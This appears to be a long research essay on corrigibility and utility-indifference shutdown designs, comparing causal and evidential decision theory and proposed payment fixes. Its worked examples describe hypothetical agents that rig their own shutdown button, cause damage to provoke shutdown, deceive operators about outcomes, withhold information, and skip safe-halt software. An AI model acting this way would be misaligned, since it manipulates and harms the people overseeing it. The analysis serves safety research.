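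The evidential step is in the definition of the payment. $E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1]$ is the normal utility one should expect on learning that nobody has pressed the button. With the arm in place, that would be excellent news, because it would mean the coin landed heads. A CDT agent does not treat its own act as evidence about $K$, so it replaces the weight $\Pr(K \mid A)$ with $\Pr(K)$. This does not change $u$, which already contains the payment.

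Soares and colleagues are right that the behaviour resembles what EDT would recommend, but the way their agent chooses does not explain the resemblance. One can read the agent's probabilities, $p(o; a_1)$, causally, as what would follow if it took $a_1$. Reading them evidentially would make no difference in the coin example, because the decision to build the arm is not correlated with the toss.

An ordinary employment contract can create the same incentive. Suppose an ice-cream seller earns 100 dollars in commission on a sunny day and nothing on a rainy one, and half of all days are sunny. For each sick day, the employer pays the average commission from the days the seller worked. If the seller falls ill at random, sick pay is 50 dollars. If the seller calls in sick whenever it rains, all the days worked are sunny, so sick pay rises to 100 dollars and the seller earns 100 dollars every day.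 The seller can have this incentive without believing that staying at home affects the weather.

When an EDT player in Newcomb's problem decides to take one box, the player becomes 99% confident that it contains a million dollars, so the decision is itself good news. The agent that decides to build the arm still thinks heads and tails equally likely. Its decision gives it no news, but does change what it would learn from seeing the button unpressed.

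### Changing the theory and changing the payment

We can vary the decision theory and the payment separately to find out which part of the design causes the behaviour. The alternative payment is the observation-based one, which is set by the normal utility the agent can still attain given what it actually observed.

| | Conditional payment | Observation-based payment |
|---|---|---|
| CDT agent | arm 10, watch 5 | arm 5, watch 5 |
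| EDT agent | arm 10, watch 5 | arm 5, watch 5 |

The rows are identical. Both agents gain 5 by building the arm under the conditional payment. Under the observation-based payment, heads is worth 10 and tails is worth 0 whether or not anybody presses the button, so both agents score 5 with or without the arm and will pay nothing to build it.

Decision theory does matter for another kind of news management. The coin case can be combined with Newcomb's problem by replacing the toss with a predictor that is right 99% of the time. The predictor lays the coin under a cloth, heads up if it expects the agent to light a lamp and tails up otherwise. Lighting the lamp lowers $U_N$ by 1. There is no arm, and the programmers' reasons for pressing the button have nothing to do with the coin.

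An EDT agent values lighting the lamp at 0.99 × 10 − 1 = 8.9 and leaving it dark at 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, so it lights the lamp. A CDT agent that assigns probability $h$ to heads values lighting the lamp at $10h - 1$ and leaving it dark at $10h$, so it leaves the lamp dark. These scores are the same under either payment, provided the payment uses the same probabilities as the agent. Replacing EDT with CDT therefore stops the agent from lighting the lamp but not from building the arm, while replacing the conditional payment does the opposite.

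Soares and colleagues suggest at the end of the 2015 paper that using counterfactual instead of conditional reasoning might remove the incentive to manage the news, but they leave the details to future work. For this to work, the counterfactual has to go into the definition of the payment. If it goes only into the rule by which the agent chooses, we are in the top left cell of the table, where the agent still builds the arm.

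### Why a causal agent binds itself in advance

The arm is a precommitment, and a CDT agent can have good reasons to precommit even without a conditional payment. Newcomb's problem is the standard example. Suppose the player learns about the game before the predictor makes its guess, and has a way to guarantee taking one box. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, calls it uncontroversial that the player should use it. The commitment comes before the prediction and influences it, so the million is now one of the act's effects. If the predictor remains 99% accurate, a CDT player can expect 990,000 dollars with the commitment and 11,000 without it, because an uncommitted player will later take both boxes. The EDT calculation had the same numbers, but CDT now gives them too, so a CDT player would pay up to 979,000 dollars for the means to commit.

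Once the predictor has made its guess, a CDT player gains nothing by committing. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, describes a predictor that guesses before the player is born. Even a CDT player who could commit perfectly would take both boxes and probably leave with $1,000. A commenter on the essay *Can you control the past* makes a similar point about a CDT agent that rewrites its own decision procedure. The new procedure would take one box if the prediction came after the rewrite, and both if it came before.

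Philosophers call this ability binding. Schwarz stresses that bound players have turned their future selves into automata that carry out the plan, so they do not decide to take one box when the time comes. Meacham distinguishes binding as having extra options, each of which leads straight to the outcome of some complete plan, from binding as having the willpower to stick to a plan. Only the extra options help an agent that always follows its decision theory, because such an agent cannot resolve to do something the theory will later forbid.

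Binding oneself can be valuable even without a predictor. Meacham retells a case in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve faster and faster, finishing after two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, and the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she loses 10. No single piece determines whether she accepts infinitely many, so at each offer she does better by accepting. She accepts them all and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would get almost the whole apple and avoid the penalty.

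Eve and the Newcomb player both bind themselves because they foresee later choices that they now want to prevent. If the player were freed in front of the boxes, they would take both and gain another 1,000 dollars. The agent with the arm has no such conflict with its later self. After tails, it still wants the arm to move, and it would press the button itself if it learned about the coin in time.

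The Newcomb player and the indifferent agent also gain different things. When the player commits, the predictor puts money in the box, which is what the player wanted. A player who pays 1,000 dollars to commit therefore recovers that sum many times over. The agent's arm secures a larger compensation term, which the designer added only to offset the effect of a press. The arm does nothing to advance $U_N$, the goal that the designer wrote down, so the resources used on it are wasted.

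An EDT player and the indifferent agent can both have a reason to avoid information, though again the reasons differ. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which the experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box unless the player pays them a dollar. An EDT player who knows the contents takes both boxes, and the predictor will probably have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. So an EDT player pays the dollar to stay ignorant, which keeps it from taking both boxes later. The indifferent agent looks away from the coin until the arm has acted because its payment depends on what it has seen, and a CDT agent with that payment would look away too.

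None of this shows that a general habit of committing leaves agents better off. Schwarz invents a game called Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon puts a million dollars in the opaque box only if it finds that the player would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in this game. Those who would have taken both in the original leave with 1,001,000 dollars, and the committed one-boxers leave with 1,000. A commenter objects that people often reward trustworthiness and that vengeful demons are rare, which seems a fair reason to expect commitment to help usually. But it would then help because of how other people respond to it, whereas the coin case has no predictor and the arm is valuable only because of the payment formula.

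### Two kinds of good news

Gallow agrees with Lewis about Newcomb's problem but thinks CDT goes too far in ignoring what an act reveals. Gallow argues that one should disregard the news an act carries about goods the world has already provided, such as a million dollars in a box, but take account of news about how much the act itself will improve on what is already there.

His example is a traveller who must go to Aleppo or Damascus. Death has predicted the traveller's choice and is waiting in one of the cities. There is a 90% chance that Death is in Damascus if the traveller goes there, and a 60% chance that Death is in Aleppo if the traveller goes there instead. Survival is worth 10 and death 0.

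A CDT traveller will be dissatisfied with either decision. A traveller who decides on Aleppo can expect 4 there and 6 in Damascus, while one who decides on Damascus can expect 1 there and 9 in Aleppo. CDT recommends Aleppo if the traveller's probability of going there is below four fifths, and Damascus if it is above. Gallow's rule compares the shortfalls. Deciding on Aleppo gives the traveller the news that Damascus would have been better by 2, and deciding on Damascus gives the news that Aleppo would have been better by 8, so the rule recommends Aleppo.

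Under Gallow's rule, as under EDT and CDT, the agent builds the arm rather than watching. Building the arm brings no news about what the world has provided, since the probability of heads stays at 50%. It also improves matters by 5 according to the agent's own utility function, whichever act the agent expects to choose.

The distinction is more useful for examining the payment. An unpressed button might be better for the agent because a press would stop it from doing valuable work, and the designer meant the payment to compensate for that loss. It might also be better because it indicates that the coin landed heads. That is news about what the world has provided, which Gallow and Lewis agree an agent should not pursue. $E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1]$ adds the two advantages together. In the coin example, a press does not reduce normal utility, so the whole increase from 5 to 10 comes from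 what the unpressed button indicates.

### Whether Newcomb's problem supports Lewis's charge

The comparison with EDT would be less damaging if Lewis had been wrong to call EDT irrational. Philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's problem. *Can you control the past* cites a 2009 survey in which 31% favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one. Most of the rest gave no view, and more than half of those said they did not know the issue well enough.

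The case for taking one box usually begins with the fact that people who do so tend to leave with far more money. *Can you control the past* strengthens this case by removing the fallible predictor. In its example, two identical, deterministic programs receive the same inputs, and each can send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself. They must do the same thing, so they will both get a million or both get a thousand. A CDT program takes the thousand, because it cannot cause its twin to do anything. The essay treats this as a reason to reject CDT.

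Causal decision theorists reply that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational people. Meacham finds this reply consistent but unlikely to persuade anyone who disagrees. He also discusses a case by the philosopher Frank Arntzenius in which EDT loses money. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor announces whether the bettor will win. An EDT bettor prefers the Red Sox whatever the announcement, since winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2, and can expect to lose $7 over the ten games. A CDT bettor ignores the announcements, backs the Yankees and can expect to gain $7. An EDT bettor that could bind itself beforehand would also back the Yankees.

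Another defence is that EDT does not recommend taking one box. On this view, players can feel which way they are leaning before they choose, and once they have taken that feeling into account, they learn nothing more about the prediction from the choice itself. Gallow accepts that this can happen but not that it always will, because people may lack access to their own beliefs and desires, or may not know how these will lead to a choice. The defence would not help the indifferent agent anyway, because the arm creates the connection between heads and an unpressed button, and introspection would not remove it.

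Isaacs and Levinstein think that Lewis was right about EDT but chose the wrong example. They point to functional decision theory, under which agents should ask what would happen if their decision procedure gave a different output. If the predictor's guess depends on that procedure, the player should take one box. This theory does not count acts as evidence as EDT does, so taking one box cannot by itself show that someone is managing the news.

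In the paper's own example, kidnappers toss a fair coin where their prisoner, John, cannot see it. They will free him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, John sees a light that is either red or green. The probability of red is 90% after tails and 10% after heads. Whenever he sees red, he can pay a dollar to make the light red in any later round, however the coin landed. The kidnappers then erase his memory of the round. John is certain that he always makes the same choice when he sees red.

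John now sees a red light. If he is someone who doesn't pay, he should think he has a 90% chance of being tortured. If he is someone who pays, this may be a second red light that he rigged himself, which would be weaker evidence about the coin, so the chance of torture is lower. An EDT prisoner therefore pays, while a CDT prisoner keeps the dollar because nothing he does to the light can change the toss.

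One objection is that John might learn from seeing red only that he sees red at least once, so paying would not change his estimate. In a preprint of the paper, Isaacs and Levinstein (2023) answer this with a variant in which the lights also differ in brightness, so that John never has the same experience twice. Paying then lowers his estimate from 90% to about 86.7%. The kidnappers torture payers exactly as often as non-payers, so the argument from wealth now counts against EDT. The example is therefore better evidence for Lewis's charge than Newcomb's problem, where the EDT player tends to leave with more money.

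John's case is also a closer match for the coin. He spends a dollar to change what a red light indicates, and the indifferent agent gives up normal utility to change what an unpressed button indicates. Neither action affects the toss. But unlike the agent, John gets no reward for changing the signal. If the kidnappers paid him a large enough sum that rose with his chance of freedom given a red light, even a CDT prisoner would rig the light, for the same reason that a CDT agent builds the arm.

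### Is the indifferent agent irrational?

*Can you control the past* defends EDT by pointing out that a rational person cannot manage the news by refusing to read the newspaper, or by writing a false report of victory over the front page. If the chance that a favoured candidate had lost was 70% before the writing, it is still 70% afterwards. The indifferent agent does not make this mistake, since it never becomes more confident of heads. It also follows CDT correctly, and would make the same choice under EDT or Gallow's revision. If rationality means having accurate beliefs and choosing well by one's own utility function, the agent is rational. Most people would also call the ice-cream seller rational and would blame whoever wrote the contract.

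The argument that the behaviour is irrational starts from the designer's intended goal, $U_N$. By $U_N$, the arm is worthless, so an agent that gives up 4.99 for it loses nearly all the utility it could expect. The agent also acts as if the arm could prevent tails. A person who did this while claiming to care only about $U_N$ would be badly confused.

The disagreement is partly about which scale to use. Sjölander complains that decision theorists often claim one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. In Newcomb's problem, both sides at least count dollars. In the coin example, an agent that builds a free arm scores 10 on its combined utility and one that watches scores 5, but both average 5 on $U_N$. Isaacs and Levinstein remark that any sensible decision theory is optimal in its own sense, so the strongest criticism is one that makes that sense look foolish. Utility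 functions can be criticised in the same way. The arm makes the combined utility look foolish as a statement of what the designer wanted, but it doesn't reveal an error in how the agent maximises it.

"Irrational" therefore describes the agent's choice poorly, though it fairly describes the design as a way to pursue $U_N$. Someone who manages the news through muddled thinking might stop once told that the act does not affect what they care about. The same explanation would not stop the indifferent agent, because it already knows that the arm has no effect on the coin. A more capable agent would build a more reliable arm.

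## Agents that can reach the button only through people

The arm can press the button after tails without anyone's cooperation. If only the operators can reach the button, the agent has to make them want to press it, which it can do by causing damage.

Soares and colleagues describe two ways an agent without access to its own button might manage the news. It may commit in advance to destructive acts after any disappointing result, so that people shut it down. As with the arm that presses on heads, it also has a reason to modify people who would shut it down after what it regards as very good news. The paper gives no numbers for either behavior. The figures below are new and apply its formula to the coin example.

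### Damage that makes people press

Normal utility, $U_N$, is again 10 for heads and 0 for tails. Before the toss, the agent can set up an automatic process that does serious damage if the coin lands tails. The damage lowers $U_N$ by 100, so tails is now worth −100. The operators notice and press the button with probability $q$, and nobody presses it after heads.

The agent ranks its first actions by the average $U_N$ over the cases without a press. With the process in place, these are heads, which has probability 1/2, and tails followed by a lapse on the operators' part, which has probability $(1-q)/2$. The plan therefore scores

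$$\frac{10 - 100\,(1-q)}{1 + (1-q)}$$

If the operators press the button 99% of the time, setting up the process scores 9/1.01, or about 8.91. Doing nothing scores 5, so the agent sets up the process.

| Case, with $q$ = 99% | Probability | $U_N$ | Counts towards the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, no press | 50% | 10 | yes |
| Tails, damage, press | 49.5% | −100 | no |
| Tails, damage, no press | 0.5% | −100 | yes |

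The damage occurs half the time and lowers the average $U_N$ over all cases from 5 to −45. But 99% of it occurs when somebody presses the button, and the score excludes those cases. After a press, the conditional compensation gives the agent whatever it could have expected without one, so it loses nothing by having caused the damage first.

Adding a penalty for the damage to the shutdown utility, $U_S$, would not help, because the compensating term would cancel it. Soares and colleagues prove more generally (Theorem 6) that the indifferent agent takes any action that scores even slightly higher on $U_N$ when nobody presses the button, however low it scores on $U_S$ when somebody does.

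The agent would also be willing to carry out its threat. If it could cancel the process after seeing tails, and the payment still made a press worth 8.91, going ahead would be worth 0.99 × 8.91 − 0.01 × 100 = 7.82, compared with 0 for cancelling. Unlike most blackmailers, who would rather not carry out their threats, this agent wants the reaction that the damage provokes.

### Why unreliable operators are a poor defence

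The plan is no longer worthwhile for the agent when $q$ falls below about 95%. More generally, damage that loses the agent $c$ after tails is worth doing only if $q$ exceeds $c/(c+5)$.

| Cost of the damage by $U_N$ | Operators must press more often than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% |
| 10 | 66.7% |
| 100 | 95.2% |
| 1,000 | 99.5% |
| 10,000 | 99.95% |

The agent is deterred only by the chance that it does the damage and nobody presses the button, so it gains more by provoking people the more dependably they use the button as intended. If operators miss one such incident in ten, they are safe from the plan with a loss of 100, because it would score 0. If better alarms reduce their misses to one in a hundred, the same plan scores 8.91.

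Careless operators are no safer, because they would also miss real emergencies. The agent can choose what damage to do, so operators who ignore small incidents give it a reason to cause large ones. Suppose a minor incident carries a penalty of 1 and gets the operators to press half the time. It scores 9.5/1.5 = 6.33, which is more than doing nothing but less than the disaster that carries a penalty of 100 and gets them to press 99% of the time.

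The losses in the table are also measured by $U_N$, which the designers may have specified wrongly. If $U_N$ leaves out something people care about, the agent can destroy it without lowering $U_N$, and any chance of provoking people to press the button makes that worthwhile. The agent's best plan is one that terrifies people but barely lowers $U_N$.

### Changing the people who press after good news

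The operators might well press the button after news that the agent counts as good. They installed the button because $U_N$ may be flawed, and a result that scores highly on $U_N$ could be what alarms them. Suppose the agent gains control of a large stock of resources if a coin lands heads. The operators press 90% of the time if they hear heads, 10% if they hear tails, and 50% if they hear nothing.

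| What the operators hear | Press after heads | Press after tails | Press overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 90% | 10% | 50% | 1 |
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 50% | 5 |
| The opposite of the truth | 10% | 90% | 50% | 9 |

The agent would sacrifice up to 4 units of normal utility to keep the operators ignorant and up to 8 to make them believe the opposite of what happened. It could also persuade the operators to welcome heads and fear tails.

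As with the arm, someone who checked only the overall chance of shutdown would find no manipulation. The 2015 paper's theorems about fixed rewards cover only actions that shift this chance, and Soares and colleagues warn that many manipulative actions do not shift it.

### The frightened user

*Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* gives a popular version of the argument. It is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who also co-wrote the 2015 paper. The page is unsigned and written on behalf of people who worked on the problem at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to the site's home page, "Mitch, Rob, and the rest of the MIRI communications team" assembled the supplement.

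In the page's dialogue, a computer scientist repeatedly proposes ways to let a button switch an agent from one utility function to another. The early proposals fail in the same way as a fixed shutdown reward. If the agent can score higher by being shut down, it has a reason to scare the user into pressing the button, and rescaling the two functions helps only until the agent's prospects change. The final proposal is described only as "some other clever idea". The reply is that it amounts to making the agent believe nobody can ever press the button, which leads it to "terrify the user whenever it gets a setback". The agent reasons that if setbacks always lead to a press, and a press is impossible, then setbacks are impossible too.

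An agent that always prefers shutdown would frighten the user after good news too, whereas the last agent only wants presses to coincide with setbacks. The page attributes the last agent's behavior to its "injured belief system", but the indifferent agent behaves the same way with accurate beliefs.

According to a footnote to this passage, some proposed ideas have failed this way, but not every solution necessarily would. In the comments on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a LessWrong post that reproduces the page, one commenter says the problem already has a known fix. Others reject the framework, arguing that people, companies and language models do not behave like expected utility maximisers, so a difficulty with such maximisers may reveal little about AI systems in general. A defender replies that the framework is still the best available theory of rational agents. The supplement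 compares the puzzle to a textbook exercise about a perfect sphere rolling down a frictionless slope, on the grounds that anyone who cannot solve the simple case will struggle with the real one.

That comparison is fair to a point. The simple case shows that a particular reward creates a particular incentive. Whether a trained system would have that incentive depends on whether its training gave it a similar reward, and we can't learn that from the simple case.

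### An agent that only wants to be shut down

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, defend a design for an agent that would make people press the shutdown button whatever it observes. The agent's only final goal is to be shut down. The designers block its access to the button, for example by locking the button in a safe, and grant access in exchange for completed tasks. If the agent learns to crack the safe, it presses the button, so a dangerous new ability leads it to disable itself.

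In the coin example, if operators press the button only after damage, this agent would do damage after heads as well as after tails. Goldstein and Robinson accept that it has a reason to manipulate people. They separate two worries, that the manipulation will hurt people and that people will shut the agent down too often for it to be useful, and they think designers can manage both.

Their main reply is that the design fails safely. If an agent that should draw cute animals starts drawing disturbing ones to get itself turned off, people turn it off and adjust the next version. The reply partly applies to the indifferent agent, which also shuts down when the button is pressed and whose designers also learn something. For either agent, though, the reply works only if people can recover from the damage. They can recover more easily from disturbing pictures than from whatever it takes to alarm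 operators who have grown used to minor incidents.

They also suggest a slow shutdown, in which people cut the agent's computing power until it is almost off and can do nothing to speed up the process. Misbehaviour then becomes a worse route to shutdown than doing the work. This would not deter the indifferent agent, because the conditional payment compensates it for the worse outcome when the button is pressed.

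The locked safe would not work as a tripwire for the indifferent agent either. An indifferent agent that cracked the safe would press the button after bad news but keep running with its new ability after good news. Goldstein and Robinson also propose using shutdown-seeking agents only to test the development process, then building agents with other goals to deploy. This avoids manipulation in deployment because the deployed agents don't have the shutdown goal, so it doesn't help if those agents are indifferent ones.

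Giving in to the agent early helps more. Goldstein and Robinson note that if people catch their agent trying to disempower humanity so that it can shut down, they can simply let it shut down. If the operators likewise promised the indifferent agent that they would press the button whenever it asked, then after tails it could ask politely instead of doing damage. Asking would lose it no points, so it would score 10 and have no reason to hurt anyone. But the agent could then take gambles at terrible odds and ask to be shut down whenever it lost.

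Goldstein and Robinson say the main advantage of utility indifference over shutdown-seeking is that it avoids manipulation. This overstates the advantage, since the indifferent agent still has a reason to influence when people press the button. Their objection to utility indifference seems sound. It is probably much easier to train an agent to value shutdown than to train one with exactly the right balance between two goals.

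### When indifference leaves people in control

Carey and Everitt worked out conditions under which utility indifference does keep people able to shut the agent down. Their model separates the human's request for shutdown from the shutdown itself, which includes any subagents. It also gives the human a utility function, $U$, that may differ from the agent's $U_N$. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three requirements:

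- *Obedience:* the agent shuts down if the human requests it.
- *Vigilance:* the human requests shutdown whenever, given what they have observed, they can expect a better result with the agent shut down than with it running.
- *Caution:* if the agent shut down, the human's expected utility would be at least zero, where zero stands for a neutral result.

A vigilant human asks for shutdown whenever it is needed, and may also ask when it is not. Without the caution requirement, an agent could make itself so indispensable that even a vigilant human would have no reason to ask. Carey and Everitt prove that any agent meeting all three requirements is beneficial, meaning the human's expected utility is at least zero.

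Their version of utility indifference uses the 2015 paper's conditional utility adjustment but replaces the button press with a request, so the scores calculated above apply unchanged.

They show that the indifferent agent meets a weaker version of the standard if the penalty for failing to shut down is large enough and four conditions hold. The weaker version requires the agent to obey only the requests that people actually make.

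1. Every first choice that maximises $U_N$ given no request leaves the human vigilant.
2. After every such choice, the agent can still obey any request that comes.
3. Whatever the agent does, there is some chance that the human requests shutdown and some chance that they don't.
4. Whatever the agent does, caution holds.

Carey and Everitt call the first two a bridging assumption, since they assume that if the agent is indifferent to the request, people will stay vigilant and the agent will still be able to shut down. The first is the hardest to secure, because it requires people to be vigilant with probability one.

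If $U_N$ exactly matches how people value the results, the fourth condition fails for the damage valued at −100. If the agent does this damage after tails and shuts down, people average 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45, which is below zero.

The first condition can fail only if pressing the button would still do some good. If all the damage is done before anyone can press, operators who fail to press still count as vigilant. If a press would limit the loss to 60, they should press every time, and a lapse rate of 1% violates the condition. If operators never lapse, the condition holds and the agent's plan scores a full 10. Perfect vigilance therefore doesn't protect people from this plan, and only the requirement of caution rules it out.

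Vigilance also depends on what people know. Carey and Everitt calculate the human's expected utility from what the agent actually does, so operators who trust a reversed report of the coin can fail to be vigilant without realising it. Operators who get no report can still count as vigilant. Suppose that letting the agent run is worth −20 to them after heads and 30 after tails, and that shutdown is worth 0. Without a report, they can expect 5 from letting it run, so they count as vigilant even if they never press the button. With a true report, they could press it after heads and expect 15. Contrary to what Carey and Everitt say, a cautious agent that ensures vigilance by their definition can avoid shutdown by withholding information, provided that people still expect to do at least as well by letting it run as by shutting it down.

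Their own counterexample to utility indifference involves a more direct kind of manipulation. A human operator is equally likely to want shutdown or not, and will ask for it exactly when they want it unless the agent manipulates them. The indifferent agent manipulates the operator because this raises its normal utility when no request comes. It obeys every request, but the operator sometimes fails to make one, and the operator's expected utility falls to −1/4. The problem here is that the agent has no reason to protect the operator's judgement, not that it manages the news.

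Even if all four conditions hold, the agent may provoke people into pressing the button. Suppose the worst damage it can do leaves people only 4 worse off and is over before anyone can press. Suppose also that there is a tiny chance of a press for unrelated reasons. Then shutdown never leaves people below zero on average, and the other conditions also hold. If operators press 99% of the time after damage, the agent scores about 9.86 by doing damage after tails, so it does. People average 3, instead of the 5 they would have averaged if the agent had only watched the coin. The agent is still beneficial by Carey and Everitt's definition. They acknowledge that an agent meeting their full standard might manipulate people into being vigilant, as long as it does enough good to offset the harm.

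## Paying the agent according to what it actually observed

The arm, the damage and the reversed coin report all benefit the agent because each changes which cases end with the button unpressed, and an average over those cases sets the conditional payment. An early fix removes that average.

MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced the corrigibility paper in October 2014, three months before the workshop that published it. In the online discussion that followed, a commenter called Karl suggested working out the payment from what the agent could still achieve after its observation. If somebody presses the button, the agent receives $U_S$, plus the best $U_N$ still attainable, minus the best $U_S$ attainable:

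$$U(a_1, o, a_2) = \begin{cases} U_N(a_1, o, a_2) & \text{if } o \text{ shows no press} \\ U_S(a_1, o, a_2) + \max_b U_N(a_1, o, b) - \max_b U_S(a_1, o, b) & \text{if } o \text{ shows a press} \end{cases}$$

Here $b$ ranges over the agent's available final actions, so $\max_b U_N(a_1, o, b)$ is the highest normal utility it could still get after doing $a_1$ and observing $o$. The two added terms are the observation-based payment.

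Karl's formula, as posted, has the two cases swapped, so it describes an agent that shuts down if people leave the button alone and carries on if they press it. His explanation shows that he meant the version above, since he wanted an agent that chooses its first action as if it would keep pursuing $U_N$ even after a press.

The corrected formula does this. After a press, the payment is the same whatever the agent does next, so the agent picks the final action that is best by $U_S$ and shuts down. The two $U_S$ terms then cancel, which leaves $\max_b U_N(a_1, o, b)$. If nobody presses, the agent picks the final action that is best by $U_N$ and gets $\max_b U_N(a_1, o, b)$ again. Its expected utility is therefore

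$$E[U; a_1] = \sum_o p(o; a_1)\, \max_b U_N(a_1, o, b)$$

This sum covers every observation, whether or not the button is pressed, and weights each by its real probability. The indifferent agent plans as if no press will come, whereas Karl's agent expects presses at their true rate but plans as if they won't stop it from working.

### Why the arm no longer gains anything

In the coin example, heads is worth 10 and tails is worth 0, whatever the agent does afterwards. Shutdown is still worth 3 under $U_S$, so if the coin lands tails and the button is pressed, the payment is 0 − 3 = −3.

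| With the arm built | Conditional payment | Observation-based payment |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, no press | 10 | 10 |
| Tails, the arm presses | 3 + 7 = 10 | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| Score for the arm | 10 | 5 |
| Score for watching | 5 | 5 |

An arm that costs $c$ now scores $5 - c$, so the agent rejects it even if $c$ is only a hundredth of a unit. With Karl's payment, tails is worth 0 whether or not the button is pressed, so the agent gains nothing by moving tails from the unpressed cases to the pressed ones. For the same reason, it wouldn't give up anything to remove an arm that presses the button on heads.

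The other schemes fail too. A gamble that yields 100 once in a thousand tries scores 0.1 with or without an arm, so the agent takes the certain 50. Setting up damage worth −100 after tails scores 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45 even if the operators always press, because a press no longer wipes out the loss. Lying to the operators about the coin leaves the score at 5. Looking away from the coin doesn't help, because an agent that sees only the button, and knows that the arm presses after tails, can infer from a press that the coin landed tails and that the best it could still attain was 0.

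The repair does leave a tie. If the arm is free, building it scores 5 and so does watching, and the formula doesn't determine which the agent chooses.

### Alice, Bob and two London landmarks

The commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* who said the problem had a known fix had independently found much the same idea, which he explained with a story. Bob is walking through London to Tower Bridge. When he arrives, he will earn £1 for every minute left until midnight. Alice is running her own errands and carries a radio transmitter with a button. If anyone presses the button, for any reason, Bob's goal changes from Tower Bridge to St Paul's Cathedral.

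When the button is pressed, a device records where Bob is, calculates how long he would take to reach each landmark, and adjusts his reward to make up the difference. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 minutes from the cathedral, he gets an extra £10 for the 10 minutes of delay. Bob therefore has no reason to grab the transmitter, protect it or hide from Alice. The device doesn't need to be sophisticated, because someone could write out the whole schedule of rewards in advance or have an actuary settle the account afterwards.

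The author adds that, to deal with managing the news, the device should allow for traffic at the time of the press. Suppose that at 10 p.m. there is an even chance of a jam that also blocks the pavements, so that the walk to the bridge would take 60 minutes instead of 20. Without a press, Bob earns £100 on a clear evening and £60 on a jammed one. If the button is pressed on a jammed evening, he earns £90 for reaching the cathedral and loses £30 in the adjustment, which again leaves £60. Under the conditional payment, however, Bob could ask a friend to press the button whenever there was a jam. All the evenings without a press would then be clear, so he would get £100 on the jammed ones as well.

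This works only if the device knows about the jam. If its traffic data are out of date, it will assume an average walk of 40 minutes and top Bob up to £80. A friend who spots the jam first can earn him an extra £20 by pressing straight away. The payment has to use at least as much information as whatever triggers the press. An actuary who knows everything that happened would meet this condition, but a real system's estimates might not. In the 2014 discussion, one of the paper's authors raised a similar worry about payments based on fixed expectations. Another agent that knew where those expectations were wrong would probably have a reason to exploit the errors.

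The London story is presented as a full solution to the narrow problem of switching an agent between two goals at any moment without giving it a reason to control the switch. That is true if the information is accurate and pressing the button affects nothing else. But *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* also asks for an agent that keeps the code for the switch when it could delete it, and that puts the same button on any robots it builds. Bob would do neither if he had to give up anything for it. According to the story, he won't spend even a second on a route that passes near both landmarks, because the adjustment will compensate him if his goal changes.

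### The agent spends nothing on being able to shut down

Bob's refusal to prepare is harmless in London, but Soares and colleagues describe a case where such a refusal would be harmful. An agent starting a construction project has to write the software that will run the heavy machinery. It can make the machines halt safely when someone presses the shutdown button, or it can skip that work.

By Theorem 6, the indifferent agent leaves out the safe software if doing so raises $U_N$ at all, however much it lowers $U_S$. For example, it would leave the software out to gain 0.01 of normal utility, even if its machines would then ignore the button and a press would be worth −1,000 by $U_S$ instead of 3.

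| Software | $U_N$ if no press | $U_S$ after a press | Payment | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines halt | 9.99 | 3 | 6.99 | 9.99 |
| Machines keep going | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The payment subtracts whatever $U_S$ the agent can get. If the agent makes shutdown disastrous, that $U_S$ falls, and the payment grows by exactly the same amount. The agent ends up 0.01 better off with the dangerous machines even if someone presses the button.

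Karl's payment gives the same figures because it also subtracts the highest attainable $U_S$. It removes the agent's reason to manage the news, but Theorem 6 still holds. Soares and colleagues had expected the problem in Theorem 6 to be the harder of the two to fix, because the method keeps the agent from caring about the button by cancelling $U_S$.

Another commenter tried to repair both faults at once. His first formula led the agent to maximise

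$$E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1] + E[U_S \mid \text{press}; a_1]$$

This gives $U_S$ some influence over the first action, but Karl pointed out that the agent would now manage the news for both $U_N$ and $U_S$. Building the arm scores 10 + 3 = 13 and watching scores 5 + 3 = 8, so the agent still builds the arm. It also gains by preventing presses when shutting down would go badly. If a shutdown is equally likely to be clean, worth 3, or messy, worth −7, presses at random times average −2. By blocking every press that would lead to a messy shutdown, the agent raises this average to 3, and it would give up to 5 units of $U_N$ to do so.

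The commenters then settled on a formula that takes both utility functions into account after every observation. The designer picks a fixed probability of shutdown, $w$, which need not match the real chance of a press:

$$U(a_1, o, a_2) = \begin{cases} (1-w)\, U_N(a_1, o, a_2) + w \max_b U_S(a_1, o, b) & \text{if } o \text{ shows no press} \\ w\, U_S(a_1, o, a_2) + (1-w) \max_b U_N(a_1, o, b) & \text{if } o \text{ shows a press} \end{cases}$$

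In each case, only one term depends on the final action. The agent maximises $U_N$ if nobody presses and $U_S$ if somebody does, and either way it ends up with

$$(1-w) \max_b U_N(a_1, o, b) + w \max_b U_S(a_1, o, b)$$

It therefore chooses its first action as though it will have to shut down with probability $w$, regardless of what it observes or does to the button. As $w$ approaches zero, its first choice approaches that of Karl's agent.

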